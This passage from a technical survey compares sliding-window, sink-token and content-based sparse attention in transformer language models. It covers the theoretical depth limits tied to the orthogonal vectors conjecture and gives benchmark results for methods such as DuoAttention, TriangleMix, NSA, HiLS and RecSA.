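Zaheer and colleagues also prove that a sparse encoder and decoder can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, if they compute with unlimited precision. Their decoder is causal, but its pattern includes links to selected distant positions. Full attention can find what the machine last wrote in a given memory cell in one step. The sparse decoder instead checks one earlier machine step per token and keeps the best match so far, so simulating *T* steps takes about *T*²/2 tokens. In their language experiments, they used sparse attention in the encoder and full attention in the decoder.

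The sink-plus-window pattern has no such distant links. With renumbered positions, the next token depends only on the sinks and a limited number of recent tokens. Because the vocabulary is also finite, the model is a finite-state machine, though one with an enormous number of states.

### A task that one full-attention layer solves

Zaheer and colleagues also describe a task on which sparse patterns do badly. Given *n* unit vectors, the model must output, for each one, the vector furthest from it. The squared distance between unit vectors *u* and *v* is 2 − 2*u*·*v*, so the vector furthest from *u* has the smallest dot product with it. A single full-attention layer can find this vector by using −*u* as the query and *u* as both key and value, if it puts all its weight on the highest score.

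With sparse attention, the task needs almost *n* layers if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can decide in time *n*^(2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, whether a list of *n* vectors contains two that are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. The vectors are made of zeros and ones and have slightly more than log *n* entries each.

1. A sparse layer evaluates about *n* pairs, up to logarithmic factors, so ℓ layers need about *n*ℓ operations.
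2. Once the model has found the furthest vector for each input, *n* more dot products reveal whether any pair is orthogonal.
3. If ℓ were only *n*^(1−ε), the whole procedure would take about *n*^(2−ε) operations, which the conjecture rules out.

The argument assumes that the number of heads and the size of the vectors grow no faster than a power of log *n*. It describes how the number of layers must grow with *n*, but doesn't give a specific layer count for a text of 4,096 tokens.

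### The orthogonal vectors conjecture after October 2026

When Zaheer and colleagues published their result in 2020, the orthogonal vectors conjecture was one of a group of widely trusted hypotheses about the speed of algorithms. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted several of the others, but not this one. It gave an algorithm that decides whether three of *n* numbers sum to zero in time *n*^1.9992 instead of *n*², and it reduced the time for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from *n*³ to *n*^2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the underlying algorithm.

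Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which holds that certain logic puzzles have no method much faster than trying every solution. This matters more here, because SETH was the main support for the orthogonal vectors conjecture. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture can still be true although SETH is false. In November 2026, Chukhin (2026) described the conjecture in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* as still open, even for pairs of vectors. The best known algorithm is faster than checking every pair, but its advantage vanishes as the vectors get longer.

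Two results from that month replace part of the lost support. Chukhin proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of levels need almost *n*² gates to solve the orthogonal vectors problem when the number of entries in each vector is a suitable power of log *n*. The proof does not extend to transformers, because attention layers add and multiply numbers, which small circuits of this kind cannot do. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a different hypothesis about logic puzzles. This result would be enough for Zaheer and colleagues' argument, which works for any number of entries up to a power of log *n*, but the new hypothesis is unproven.

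The lower bound on depth in Big Bird therefore still depends on a conjecture, which has less support now than it had in 2020. This affects patterns like Big Bird's, in which short paths connect all tokens and only the amount of computation is in doubt. In the sink-plus-window pattern, distance alone sets a minimum depth, without any conjecture. With 4 sink tokens and a 508-token window, information from token 5 needs at least 259 layers to reach the end of a 131,072-token text, about eight times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has.

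## What changes when only some layers use the pattern, or models are trained with it?

A single layer with full attention removes the need for extra depth, because it can carry information from any point in the text to the end in one step. The window layers above can then use that information. Developers therefore often apply a window to some layers or heads and leave full attention in the others.

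This gives up part of what made the fixed pattern attractive. If a fraction *f* of the attention heads keeps every earlier token and the rest keep *w* tokens, the cache for a text of *n* tokens shrinks to this share of its full size:

```
f + (1 − f) · w/n
```

If a fraction *f* of the layers use full attention, the cache grows with the text, and the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1/*f*, however short the windows in the other layers. At 131,072 tokens, a model with full attention in every second layer and 128-token windows elsewhere needs 50% of the full cache, while one with full attention in one layer out of six and 1,024-token windows elsewhere needs 17%. The full-attention layers also bring back both causes of failure on long text, because they attend to more tokens at greater distances as the text grows. A mixed model can therefore look up distant facts only at lengths its full-attention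 layers can handle.

### Which heads of a trained model need the whole text?

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divides the heads of a trained model into two groups. Retrieval heads are those that significantly change the model's output when restricted to sinks and recent tokens. All others are streaming heads, which can use the sink-plus-window pattern with little effect on the output.

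To find out which heads are which, the method runs every head both ways and mixes the results with a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

```
output = gate · (full attention) + (1 − gate) · (sink-plus-window attention)
```

All gates start at 1, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed. A small penalty on the size of each gate pushes it toward zero. A second penalty applies when the model's final vectors differ from those it would compute with full attention. A gate therefore stays high only if switching its head to window attention would change the result. After 2,000 steps, which take a few hours on eight graphics processors, heads with gates above a chosen threshold keep full attention.

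The training text strongly affects which heads the method picks. Xiao, Tang and colleagues hid ten random passkeys of 32 words each in long passages from books, asked the model to repeat them, and counted the second penalty only on the repeated words. When they used ordinary text and counted the penalty on every token, the method picked much worse heads, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Selecting heads by where their attention weights fall also did worse.

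The table gives average scores over the 21 tasks of LongBench. The last column gives the scores when every head uses the sink-plus-window pattern, with a window long enough to use as much memory as DuoAttention.

| Model | Heads with full attention | Full attention | DuoAttention | Fixed pattern, equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, adapted to 32,000 tokens | 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
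| Llama-3-8B, adapted to a million tokens | 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 32.3 |

This is a fair test of how best to use a limited cache. For Llama-3, keeping the whole text in half the heads worked much better than keeping half the text in all the heads. The paper calls the results comparable to full attention, which is true of Llama-3 but generous for Llama-2, whose average fell by 8%. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, Llama-2's score dropped from 33.2 to 26.6.

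Llama-3 probably needs a larger share of full-attention heads because its heads share keys and values in groups of four. If one head in a group needs the whole text, the cache must keep the whole text's keys and values for all four.

Dividing the heads this way also helps maintain accuracy on long answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Llama-3-70B solved 47.9% with full attention, 47.1% with half of its heads restricted, and 5.6% with the fixed pattern in every head at the same memory budget. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the same three versions scored 79.4%, 79.4% and 77.5%.

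### Splitting a trained model by layer

In *TriangleMix*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead treat some layers differently from others. Their method applies only while the model reads the prompt. They divide the grid of queries and keys into three regions: the sink-plus-window part, the rows of the last 128 tokens, and everything else, which they call the middle.

To measure how much a region matters, they multiply every attention weight by a factor of 1, which changes nothing. They then compute how much the score of the correct answer would change if each factor changed slightly. The test task is to look up one entry in a list of random key-value pairs, with about 2,000 tokens of text.

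The middle region had a slightly higher average attention weight than the last rows but much less effect on the answer. Its effect fell almost to nothing in the upper layers, dropping between layers 10 and 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and after layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

TriangleMix therefore uses full attention in the lower layers (16 in Llama, 20 in Qwen). In the upper layers it uses eight sink tokens and a window of 512, except that the last 128 tokens of the prompt can attend to everything. He et al. compared TriangleMix with the plain fixed pattern in the same upper layers. The table gives RULER scores for prompts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and LongBench averages for Llama.

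| Pattern while reading the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, 128K | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 90.4 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 54.8 |
| Fixed pattern in every layer | 36.5 | 3.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Fixed pattern in the upper layers | 85.6 | 71.9 | 82.5 | 48.9 |
| TriangleMix | 90.2 | 77.5 | 85.3 | 54.5 |
| DuoAttention | 84.7 | 64.0 | – | 54.5 |

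Keeping full attention in the lower layers recovers most of the lost accuracy. The fixed pattern lowers Llama's RULER score by 54 points when used in all layers, but by only about five when used in the upper half. TriangleMix, which also lets the last 128 tokens attend to earlier tokens, recovers nearly all of the rest, mostly on certain tasks. On TREC, where the prompt contains many labeled examples, the score was 71.0 with full attention, 51.0 with the fixed pattern in the upper layers and 69.7 with TriangleMix.

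DuoAttention matched TriangleMix on LongBench but fell behind on long RULER prompts, and its training did not converge on Qwen2.5.

He et al. attribute the unimportance of the middle region to a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model must predict the next token at every position, so its upper layers need distant text everywhere, but when it answers a question, only the predictions after the prompt matter. They tested this on 100 Wikipedia articles by hiding distant tokens from queries 512 to 1,024 in the last 16 layers. Perplexity rose from 8.02 to 8.34 just after that stretch, but only from 7.79 to 7.81 near the end of the 2,048 tokens.

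The overall speedup is modest. At 128,000 tokens, attention in a single upper layer took 49 milliseconds instead of 750, but the wait for the first word of the answer fell only from 34.5 to 23.4 seconds. This is because the lower layers still do full attention. Memory use does not fall much either, since the last 128 tokens need the keys and values of the whole prompt in every layer.

### Building the sink in during training

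The methods so far use the sinks a model already has, but a developer training a new model can give it a designated sink from the start. Xiao and colleagues tested this in the StreamingLLM paper by training three 160-million-parameter models under identical settings. The first used ordinary softmax. The second added 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. The third began every training text with the same placeholder token, whose vector the model learned.

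The table gives perplexity on one book, with 1,024 visible tokens in every case.

| Model | 0+1024 | 1+1023 | 2+1022 | 4+1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned sink needs only that one token. The practical benefit is small, though, since the ordinary model does as well with two initial tokens and all three models end up at a perplexity of about 18. More surprisingly, the first column shows that without any initial tokens, the ordinary model gets about 54% worse, while the model with a learned sink collapses. A model trained with a dedicated sink depends entirely on that one token, so the software must never delete it.

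The zero sink failed even though its extra slot is always visible. A key of zeros scores 0 with every query, so to put 90% of its weight on that slot with 1,023 other tokens visible, a head would have to push the other scores down to about −9. A learned key can get a high score by pointing in the direction that most queries share. That is probably why the heads of the zero-sink model kept using the first tokens of the text, whereas most heads in the experiments by Gu and colleagues moved their sink to a learned key with a value of zero.

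OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, build the sink into the formula. Each head has a learned number *b* that joins the softmax total but contributes nothing to the output:

```
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / ( exp(b) + Σ_m exp(score(i, m)) )
```

With *b* = 0, this is the zero sink. With *b* = 8 and 1,020 visible tokens that all score 0, the bias takes 74.5% of the weight, the same share as the sink token in the earlier example. The weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to one, so a head can output almost nothing without using the first token as a sink. Unlike a learned key's score, *b* does not depend on the query, but a head can still respond to the input by raising or lowering its other scores. A window layer with this bias does not need to keep the start of the text, so it has no sink that gets farther away as the text grows.

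### Window layers in released models

Several open models combine window layers with full-attention layers. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) alternates the two, and Gemma 3 (2025) has five window layers for each full-attention layer. Gemma 3 also shortened the window from 4,096 tokens to 1,024. The main reason is to save memory, because a window layer's cache stops growing once the window is full.

The gpt-oss models alternate sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, one to one, and their window is only 128 tokens. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* (by Loïc Cabannes and colleagues, mostly at Meta) places that at the lower end of the usual range for hybrid models, which goes up to 2,048 tokens.

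*ConSA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma 2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) among the models whose developers chose by hand which layers use a sliding window. It also lists Mistral, but Mistral 7B had a window in every layer, so it belongs with the pure window models.

An evenly interleaved layout treats all layers alike, although a trained model's layers differ in how far back they attend. Some newer methods therefore use data to choose where to apply full attention. Chen and colleagues describe LoZA, which scores each layer of a trained model and converts the lower-scoring half to a fixed sparse pattern. In each layer, SwiAttn sends each token through either full or window attention. This saves computation but not memory, because any later token may still need the whole cache.

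### What training chooses

In ConSA, a developer sets the share of attention that should use windows, and training determines which layers or heads use them. Each layer, or each group of heads with shared keys and values, has a switch between full and window attention that starts at full. For the first billion tokens, the method draws each switch's setting at random from a distribution that it learns along with the model's weights. A penalty grows until the expected share of windows matches the target. The method then fixes the switches, and the model trains for another 100 billion tokens.

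Chen and colleagues tested learned layouts on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with 28 layers and windows of 512 tokens. They compared the larger model's average score on 11 benchmarks under several layouts. When half the head groups in every layer used windows, the learned layout scored 49.1, against 47.8 for full attention throughout. It beat a hand-designed layout with the same share of windows by 3.7%. When each whole layer used either windows or full attention, learning which layers used windows beat simple alternation by 2.8%.

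Chen and colleagues point out that most of these benchmark texts fit inside the window, so the restricted heads could attend to the whole text at test time. They attribute the gain over full attention to training, where windows may encourage more focused attention. The score on the two Chinese text-generation tasks, which depend more on distant text, fell from 39.4 to 36.9. The comparison doesn't test whether a model with the learned layout can still find a fact thousands of tokens back, which is the main reason to keep full-attention layers.

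The learned layouts always had a window in the first layer and grouped the full-attention layers into blocks in the middle of the network. When the developer allowed only 7 of 28 layers to use full attention, those layers formed two small clusters. When 21 could use it, the bottom three layers and the last one still became window layers. Gemma 2 and gpt-oss instead alternate evenly between window and full-attention layers.

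Before adding any windows, the team also examined how attention in a few layers varied across tasks. The two bottom layers they examined, which later became window layers, attended in much the same way regardless of the text. In two middle layers that kept full attention, the weights followed the evidence, forming a few sharp peaks for questions with a single answer passage and spreading over the whole text for summaries. This suggests that a mask that ignores content suits the bottom layers but not the middle ones. The analysis covered only six layers of the smaller model and texts of up to 1,500 tokens, so it supports this idea without proving it.

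The result seems to conflict with TriangleMix, which keeps full attention in the bottom layers and restricts it in the top ones, but He and colleagues tested where a single boundary should lie and never tried windows in the lowest layers alone. Xiao and colleagues had already found that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, which fits the learned layouts. ConSA may keep full attention in layers as high as the 22nd because its training loss counts the prediction at every position, while TriangleMix needs only the predictions after the prompt.

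Chen and colleagues also tried simpler gates, similar to those in DuoAttention, but trained them on ordinary text. Nearly all the gates ended up with the same value, so they gave no useful ranking of layers. Similarly, in DuoAttention's ablation, the gates separated heads well only when the training task required distant text.

### Windows can crowd out long-range learning

Training a model with a window saves computation and also affects what the other parts of the model learn. Hu, Tan and colleagues found this in NSA, a design that gives every layer both a window and a set of text blocks selected by content (*Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies*, 2026). They trained versions with 340 million parameters and tested how often each found a hidden item in 8,000 tokens of text.

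| Version | Passkey | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window and selected blocks in every layer | 99.0% | 52.2% | 11.6% |
| Trained without the window | 95.6% | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Trained without the selected blocks | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Window layers alternating with block layers | 100% | 97.8% | 22.0% |

Without selected blocks, the model finds almost nothing, as expected, but removing the window nearly tripled accuracy on the hardest item. Hu, Tan and colleagues suggest that a window is easier to learn and becomes a shortcut, so block selection gets less training. Putting the two mechanisms in separate layers improved results on all three tests. This alternating model selected the same total number of blocks but concentrated them in half the layers.

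Their final design, Alternating Sparse Attention, also changes how the layers compute keys and values. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with this design found the hidden number in 8,000 tokens every time, as full attention did, while NSA found it 66% of the time. On the identifier, all three scored within about three points of each other. Alternating Sparse Attention averaged 18.3 on 14 LongBench tasks, compared with 16.8 for NSA and 16.5 for full attention. About three quarters of its lead over NSA came from TREC alone, so the improvement is less general than the average suggests.

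Cabannes and colleagues studied the shortcut in a different kind of model, which alternates window layers with recurrent xLSTM layers. The xLSTM layers compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory and update it at each token. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on texts of 16,000 tokens, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

Longer windows did better by the usual measures. Perplexity on code was lower with the longest window than with the shortest (2.523 against 2.551), and the average score on short tasks was higher (40.9 against 39.8). An earlier study of a similar hybrid, Griffin, had compared window sizes only by perplexity and also favored longer windows. But on needle tests, averaged over types and lengths, the model with the 128-token window beat the one with the 2,048-token window by 16 points, about 34% to 18%. In texts of 131,000 tokens, the models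 with shorter windows found a single needle about 30% of the time, while the model with the longest window almost never did.

Their explanation is that most of the information a model needs during training is in the last 2,048 tokens. With a long window, the precise window layers can supply it, so there is little training pressure on the recurrent layers to learn long-range recall. A short window forces the recurrent layers to supply more of this information.

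Shorter windows improve a model only if it also has other layers that can carry distant information. Cabannes and colleagues' model made only of window layers, with a window of 128, did poorly on long texts because its 24 layers could reach back only about 3,000 tokens. The other layers need not be recurrent. The team also found that longer training windows hurt retrieval in models that alternate window layers with full attention, in tests at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The finding is therefore relevant to designs such as gpt-oss and Gemma, although the models in the experiment were far smaller.

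### Training with a random window size

A model trained with a short window cannot simply use a longer one later. When Cabannes and colleagues extended windows beyond their training size, accuracy collapsed, while halving a window of up to 1,024 tokens did little harm. They therefore varied the window during training, choosing 128 or 2,048 tokens with equal probability for each batch of text. For the last tenth of training, they kept it at 2,048 so that the model would learn to make full use of it. They compare the procedure to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the rest cannot rely on them.

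The table compares the resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model with models trained at a fixed size. The model with random windows ran with 2,048 tokens in these tests.

| Measure | Always 128 | Random | Always 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on code (lower is better) | 2.551 | 2.502 | 2.523 |
| Short tasks, average | 39.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| LongBench | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| LongBench-v2 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
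| BABILong | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |

On needle tests, the model with random windows performed about as well as the one with a fixed window of 128, and it kept nearly all of the long window's advantage on short tasks. The same was true of models with 7 billion parameters when the short window was used three times out of four.

The last three rows are weaker evidence because all the scores are low, and those on LongBench-v2 are close to the 25% expected from guessing. A fixed window of 128 scored lower than one of 2,048 on both LongBench and BABILong, so its advantage on needle tests did not carry over to more realistic tasks.

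When the team replaced the xLSTM layers with Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, random windows again matched the short window on a needle test with several questions (40.9% against 40.6%), while the fixed long window scored 28.8%. But on LongBench and BABILong, the fixed long window scored higher than both the random and short windows, with 11.4 and 9.0 compared with 9.9 and 7.2 for random windows.

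## Does choosing tokens by content do better, and what does it cost?

Content-based attention stores the whole text, as full attention does, but each token reads only the parts that match its query. On tasks that need distant facts, this works far better than a fixed pattern that uses the same amount of computation. The drawbacks are that the software must search at every step, the cache keeps growing, and the search sometimes misses the relevant passage.

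### Estimating which positions a trained model needs

MInference does not change a trained model's weights, and it chooses which positions to attend to while the model reads the prompt. Once per model, Jiang and colleagues choose a type of pattern for each head by running a reference text through the model, trying several candidates, and keeping the one whose output is closest to that of full attention. Each candidate needs about as much computation as a fixed mask with 1,000 initial and 4,000 recent tokens.

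A-shape heads then need no search. For a vertical-slash head, the software estimates the positions anew for every prompt:

1. It computes full attention weights for the last 64 tokens of the prompt only.
2. It adds up the weight that each token receives from those 64 queries. The tokens with the highest totals become visible to all later tokens.
3. It adds up the weight at each distance. The distances with the highest totals become visible to every query.

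For a block-sparse head, the software averages the queries and the keys in each block of 64 tokens, compares the averages, and keeps the best-matching pairs of blocks. A text of 131,072 tokens has 2,048 blocks, so comparing every pair of blocks takes 4,096 times fewer comparisons than scoring every pair of tokens.

At 128,000 tokens, the fixed mask cut LLaMA-3-8B's RULER score from 72.2 with full attention to 9.4, while MInference raised it to 77.6. MInference also beat full attention on GLM-4-9B (84.0 against 80.8) but did worse on Yi-9B (56.9 against 62.9). Both methods used the same models and a similar amount of computation, with no training, so the fixed mask's losses must come mostly from which tokens it allows the model to attend to rather than how many.

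The last 64 tokens of a prompt usually contain the question, so they are a good guide to which tokens matter for the answer. They may be a poor guide to which tokens matter for computing the middle of the prompt, but TriangleMix's results suggest that the upper layers can skip much of the attention from those middle tokens.

MInference cut the time to read a million tokens on one A100 graphics processor from 30 minutes to 3. At 100,000 tokens, the speedup was only 1.8-fold. Estimating which positions to attend to took 5% to 20% of the processing time. The cache is as large as with full attention, because the model still attends to every token while it writes its answer.

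### Choosing chunks by their summaries

A model can also learn during training which text to read. Most designs of this kind split the text into chunks, often of 64 tokens, and compute one summary key for each. For each new token, the model compares the token's query with all the summary keys, picks the few chunks with the highest scores, and attends to the tokens inside them.

*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSA, which runs three kinds of attention in parallel in each layer. One attends to summaries of blocks of tokens, one to the tokens in the best-scoring blocks, and one to a window of recent tokens. The layer multiplies each output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the token's vector, and adds the results. The attention weights on the summaries also score the blocks, so choosing them takes little extra computation. In a 27-billion-parameter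 model, NSA matched or beat full attention on general, long-text and reasoning tests.

How well this method chooses chunks depends on how it summarizes them. The simplest summary is the average of a chunk's keys. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* that this gives the average of the chunk's scores. Suppose one token in a 64-token chunk scores 10 against the query and the others score 0, while every token in a second 64-token chunk scores 1. The averages are 0.16 and 1, so the second chunk ranks higher. But full attention would give the first chunk 127 times as much weight, because the exponentials of its scores sum to *e*¹⁰ + 63, or about 22,089, while those of the second sum to 64*e*, or about 174.

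Their own design, HiLS, adds a special landmark token at the end of each chunk. The landmark's query gives each token *j* in the chunk a weight *p*, and these weights produce a summary key and a correction:

```
k_c      = Σ_j p_j · k_j             weighted average of the chunk's keys
b_c      = − Σ_j p_j · ln p_j        entropy of the weights
score(c) = q · k_c / √d + b_c
```

If the landmark in the first chunk puts all its weight on the important token, that chunk scores 10 + 0 = 10. In the second chunk, equal weights give 1 + ln 64 = 5.16. The chunks are now ranked correctly, and both scores match the logarithm of the chunk's total in full attention. However, the model computes the landmark's weights before it reads the question, so it has to predict which token will be relevant to a later query.

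HiLS also differs from NSA in how it learns to choose chunks. Picking the top chunks is a yes-or-no step that passes no training signal back to the scores, so HiLS computes attention inside each chosen chunk separately and weights each result by the chunk's score. If a chunk helps to predict the next token, training can then raise its score. The earlier hierarchical sparse attention (HSA), which Leng and colleagues study, works in much the same way but uses a small neural network to produce the summaries.

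### Results beyond the training length

Leng and colleagues trained their HSA model on texts of 4,000 tokens and fine-tuned it on three RULER tasks. Its average accuracy was 87.9% at 4,000 tokens, 85.8% at a million and 79.8% at 32 million, where each query read only eight chunks, or 512 tokens, outside its recent window.

Hu, Wei and colleagues compared several designs in models of 345 million parameters, trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Needle-style tasks made up 5% of the training examples. The table shows how often each model found a single needle.

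| Attention | 8K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full attention, HoPE | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 18% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| NSA | 49% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| HSA | 87% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| HiLS, HoPE | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

At 4 million tokens, HiLS still found a single needle 96% of the time, but its accuracy on tracing chains of variable assignments was 43%. The window model had no sink tokens and read only 512 tokens, while HiLS read up to about 2,560. The extra tokens cannot explain the gap between the models, since 2,560 tokens are only 2% of a 128,000-token text. HiLS also had lower perplexity at every length (5.95 against 8.47 at 512,000 tokens), although the window model's perplexity was steadier.

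NSA's low scores are less certain. In *Every Token Counts* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a small NSA model trained on 4,000 tokens found a single needle 97% of the time at that length and 60% at 64,000. Leng and colleagues' NSA model found it 23% of the time at 4,000 tokens and never at 32,000. Both groups built their NSA models as baselines for rival designs. Leng and colleagues also summarized blocks by averaging, whereas Yuan and colleagues use a small trained network. The only finding common to both experiments is that NSA gets worse beyond its training length.

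Near-perfect needle scores also overstate how well larger models handle harder tasks. *Recursive Sparse Attention* introduces RecSA, a version of Qwen3-4B with content-based attention, trained on texts of 32,000 tokens. Across all 13 RULER tasks, it scored 94.7 at that length, 60.5 at a million tokens and 49.3 at 2 million. At a million tokens, the best baseline, full attention with adjusted positions, scored 40.0, and MoBA, which averages keys, scored 12.5. RecSA found a single needle 88% to 100% of the time at a million tokens, but correctly answered only one in 16 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from different passages.

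Choosing tokens by content still leaves the problem of unfamiliar distances. RecSA solves it by numbering the chosen entries according to their place in the candidate list, as StreamingLLM does with its cache. On RULER at 131,000 tokens, RecSA scored 83.3 with this renumbering and 1.0 with ordinary RoPE positions.

### Weights of exactly zero

Vasylenko and colleagues choose tokens by changing the softmax formula. For a token with score *z*, α-entmax gives the weight

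```
weight_i = max(0, (α − 1)·z_i − τ) ^ (1 / (α − 1))
```

The threshold τ makes the weights sum to one, and any token whose (α − 1)*z* falls below τ gets a weight of exactly zero. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues use α = 1.5.

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while α-entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0, with a threshold τ of about 0.089. Adding a thousand tokens that score 0 lowers the top softmax weight to 0.007 but leaves the α-entmax weights unchanged.

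With its fixed threshold rule, α-entmax may discard relevant tokens as a text grows, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen. The adaptive version, ASEntmax, therefore multiplies all scores by δ + β(log *n*)^γ, where *n* is the length of the text. Each head computes β and γ from the token's vector, so it can sharpen or soften its attention as the text grows.

The team trained models of 420 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on a simple needle task from RULER.

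| Attention | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with scores scaled by length | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

At 16,000 tokens, setting some attention weights to zero hardly helps on its own. Scaling alone recovers most of the accuracy, and combining the two works best. On a harder needle task, ASEntmax's accuracy fell to 25.4% at 8,000 tokens, though the softmax model found no needles at that length.

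Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens can work much worse than ASEntmax on long texts. On the recall task, models that kept the top 32 tokens fell to 6.2% at four times their training length, while ASEntmax still scored 95.3% at 1,024 times the training length. The top-32 models could keep half of every 64-token training text, so training probably did little to teach them which tokens to keep. Leng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in HSA. On texts of up to a million tokens, models trained with 64 chunks per query, enough to cover the whole 4,000-token training text, scored higher than models trained with eight. At 32 million tokens, they scored lower (69.7% against 79.8%).

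ASEntmax improves accuracy, but it has to score every earlier token to find the threshold, so its computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

### What the search costs

Chunk summaries reduce the computation needed for the search, but it still grows with the length of the text. At 4 million tokens, with 64 tokens per chunk, each query in HiLS must score about 62,500 summaries to read about 2,500 tokens. A fixed mask computes no scores outside its pattern. On short texts, the search can take more time than it saves. HiLS was slower than full attention below about 16,000 tokens, but 13.5 times as fast at reading a 512,000-token prompt.

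RecSA limits this growth with a tree. It summarizes each group of 16 stored tokens, then each group of 16 summaries, and so on. A query scores the top level, then scores the children of the best 256 entries, at most 4,096 of them, and repeats this until it reaches individual tokens. Three levels are enough for a million tokens. Compared with a version that scored all the lowest-level summaries, the tree made generation 1.1 times as fast at 131,000 tokens and 1.9 times as fast at 2 million.

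Yuan and colleagues choose whole blocks because graphics processors read consecutive data much faster than scattered data. As in DuoAttention, heads that share keys and values cannot be treated separately, so NSA adds up the scores of the heads in each group and makes one choice for all of them. HiLS also processes 16 neighboring tokens together, because they tend to need the same chunks. In a text of 64,000 tokens, 16 neighbors together needed about 102 of the 1,032 chunks, compared with 32 for a single token.

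The fixed pattern's clearest advantage is storage. Content-based designs cannot delete old keys and values, because any token might match a later query. For Qwen3-4B, the keys and values of a million tokens take 137 gigabytes, while a 4+1020 cache would take about 0.14. RecSA moves keys and values to the computer's main memory and copies those of up to 4,096 tokens back per step for each group of heads. Generation slowed from about 6.1 to 8.35 milliseconds per token, still far below the 177 milliseconds of full attention.

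The search can also fail in two ways. It may miss the right chunk, which averaging makes likely. When Hu, Wei and colleagues replaced HiLS's summaries with averages, single-needle accuracy at 512,000 tokens fell from 99% to 24%. Or the model may find the right chunk but make little use of it. In Leng and colleagues' tests at 8 million tokens, most versions had the right chunk among the eight they selected, but the weaker versions ranked it too low or failed to turn it into a correct answer.

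*SSA* gives a bound on the error from leaving tokens out. If the hidden tokens would have received a share δ of the weight under full attention, then

```
|full output − sparse output|  ≤  δ · (longest hidden value + |sparse output|)
```

where the bars denote a vector's length. The bound holds for fixed masks too. Keeping the sink lowers δ in almost any text, but a fixed mask cannot lower it further when a particular text puts weight on the middle. A search can, if it finds the right tokens.

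During training, tokens in blocks that the model did not choose receive no training signal, so the model is not directly corrected for skipping them. To address this, SSA alternates at random between full and sparse attention during training and pushes their outputs toward each other, which adds about 17% overhead.

Converting an existing model takes less training than building a new one. Hu, Wei and colleagues replaced the full-attention layers of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with HiLS and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. The converted model averaged 33.2 on LongBench, compared with 31.7 for a version that kept full attention and used YaRN, but it scored lower on MMLU, at 56.6 against 59.1. Converting a model to RecSA needed only 0.62 billion tokens.

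### The window inside content-based models

Most of these designs still contain a fixed window. NSA has one as a separate branch, HiLS adds 512 recent tokens to its chosen chunks, and HSA models use windows throughout. *NOSA* (2025) describes InfLLM v2 as keeping sink tokens and a sliding window and adding selected blocks. α-entmax can also produce a window when a head uses ALiBi's distance penalty. The scores of tokens beyond some distance fall below the threshold, so those tokens get zero weight, though the cutoff depends on the text.

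Methods that select chunks by content usually keep a sliding window because a chunk has no summary until it is complete. Without the window, a token could not attend to the tokens just before it in its own chunk. Recent tokens are also the most useful for predicting the next one. RecSA is an exception, with no sink tokens and no fixed window, but it always opens the block of up to 16 tokens that contains the current token.

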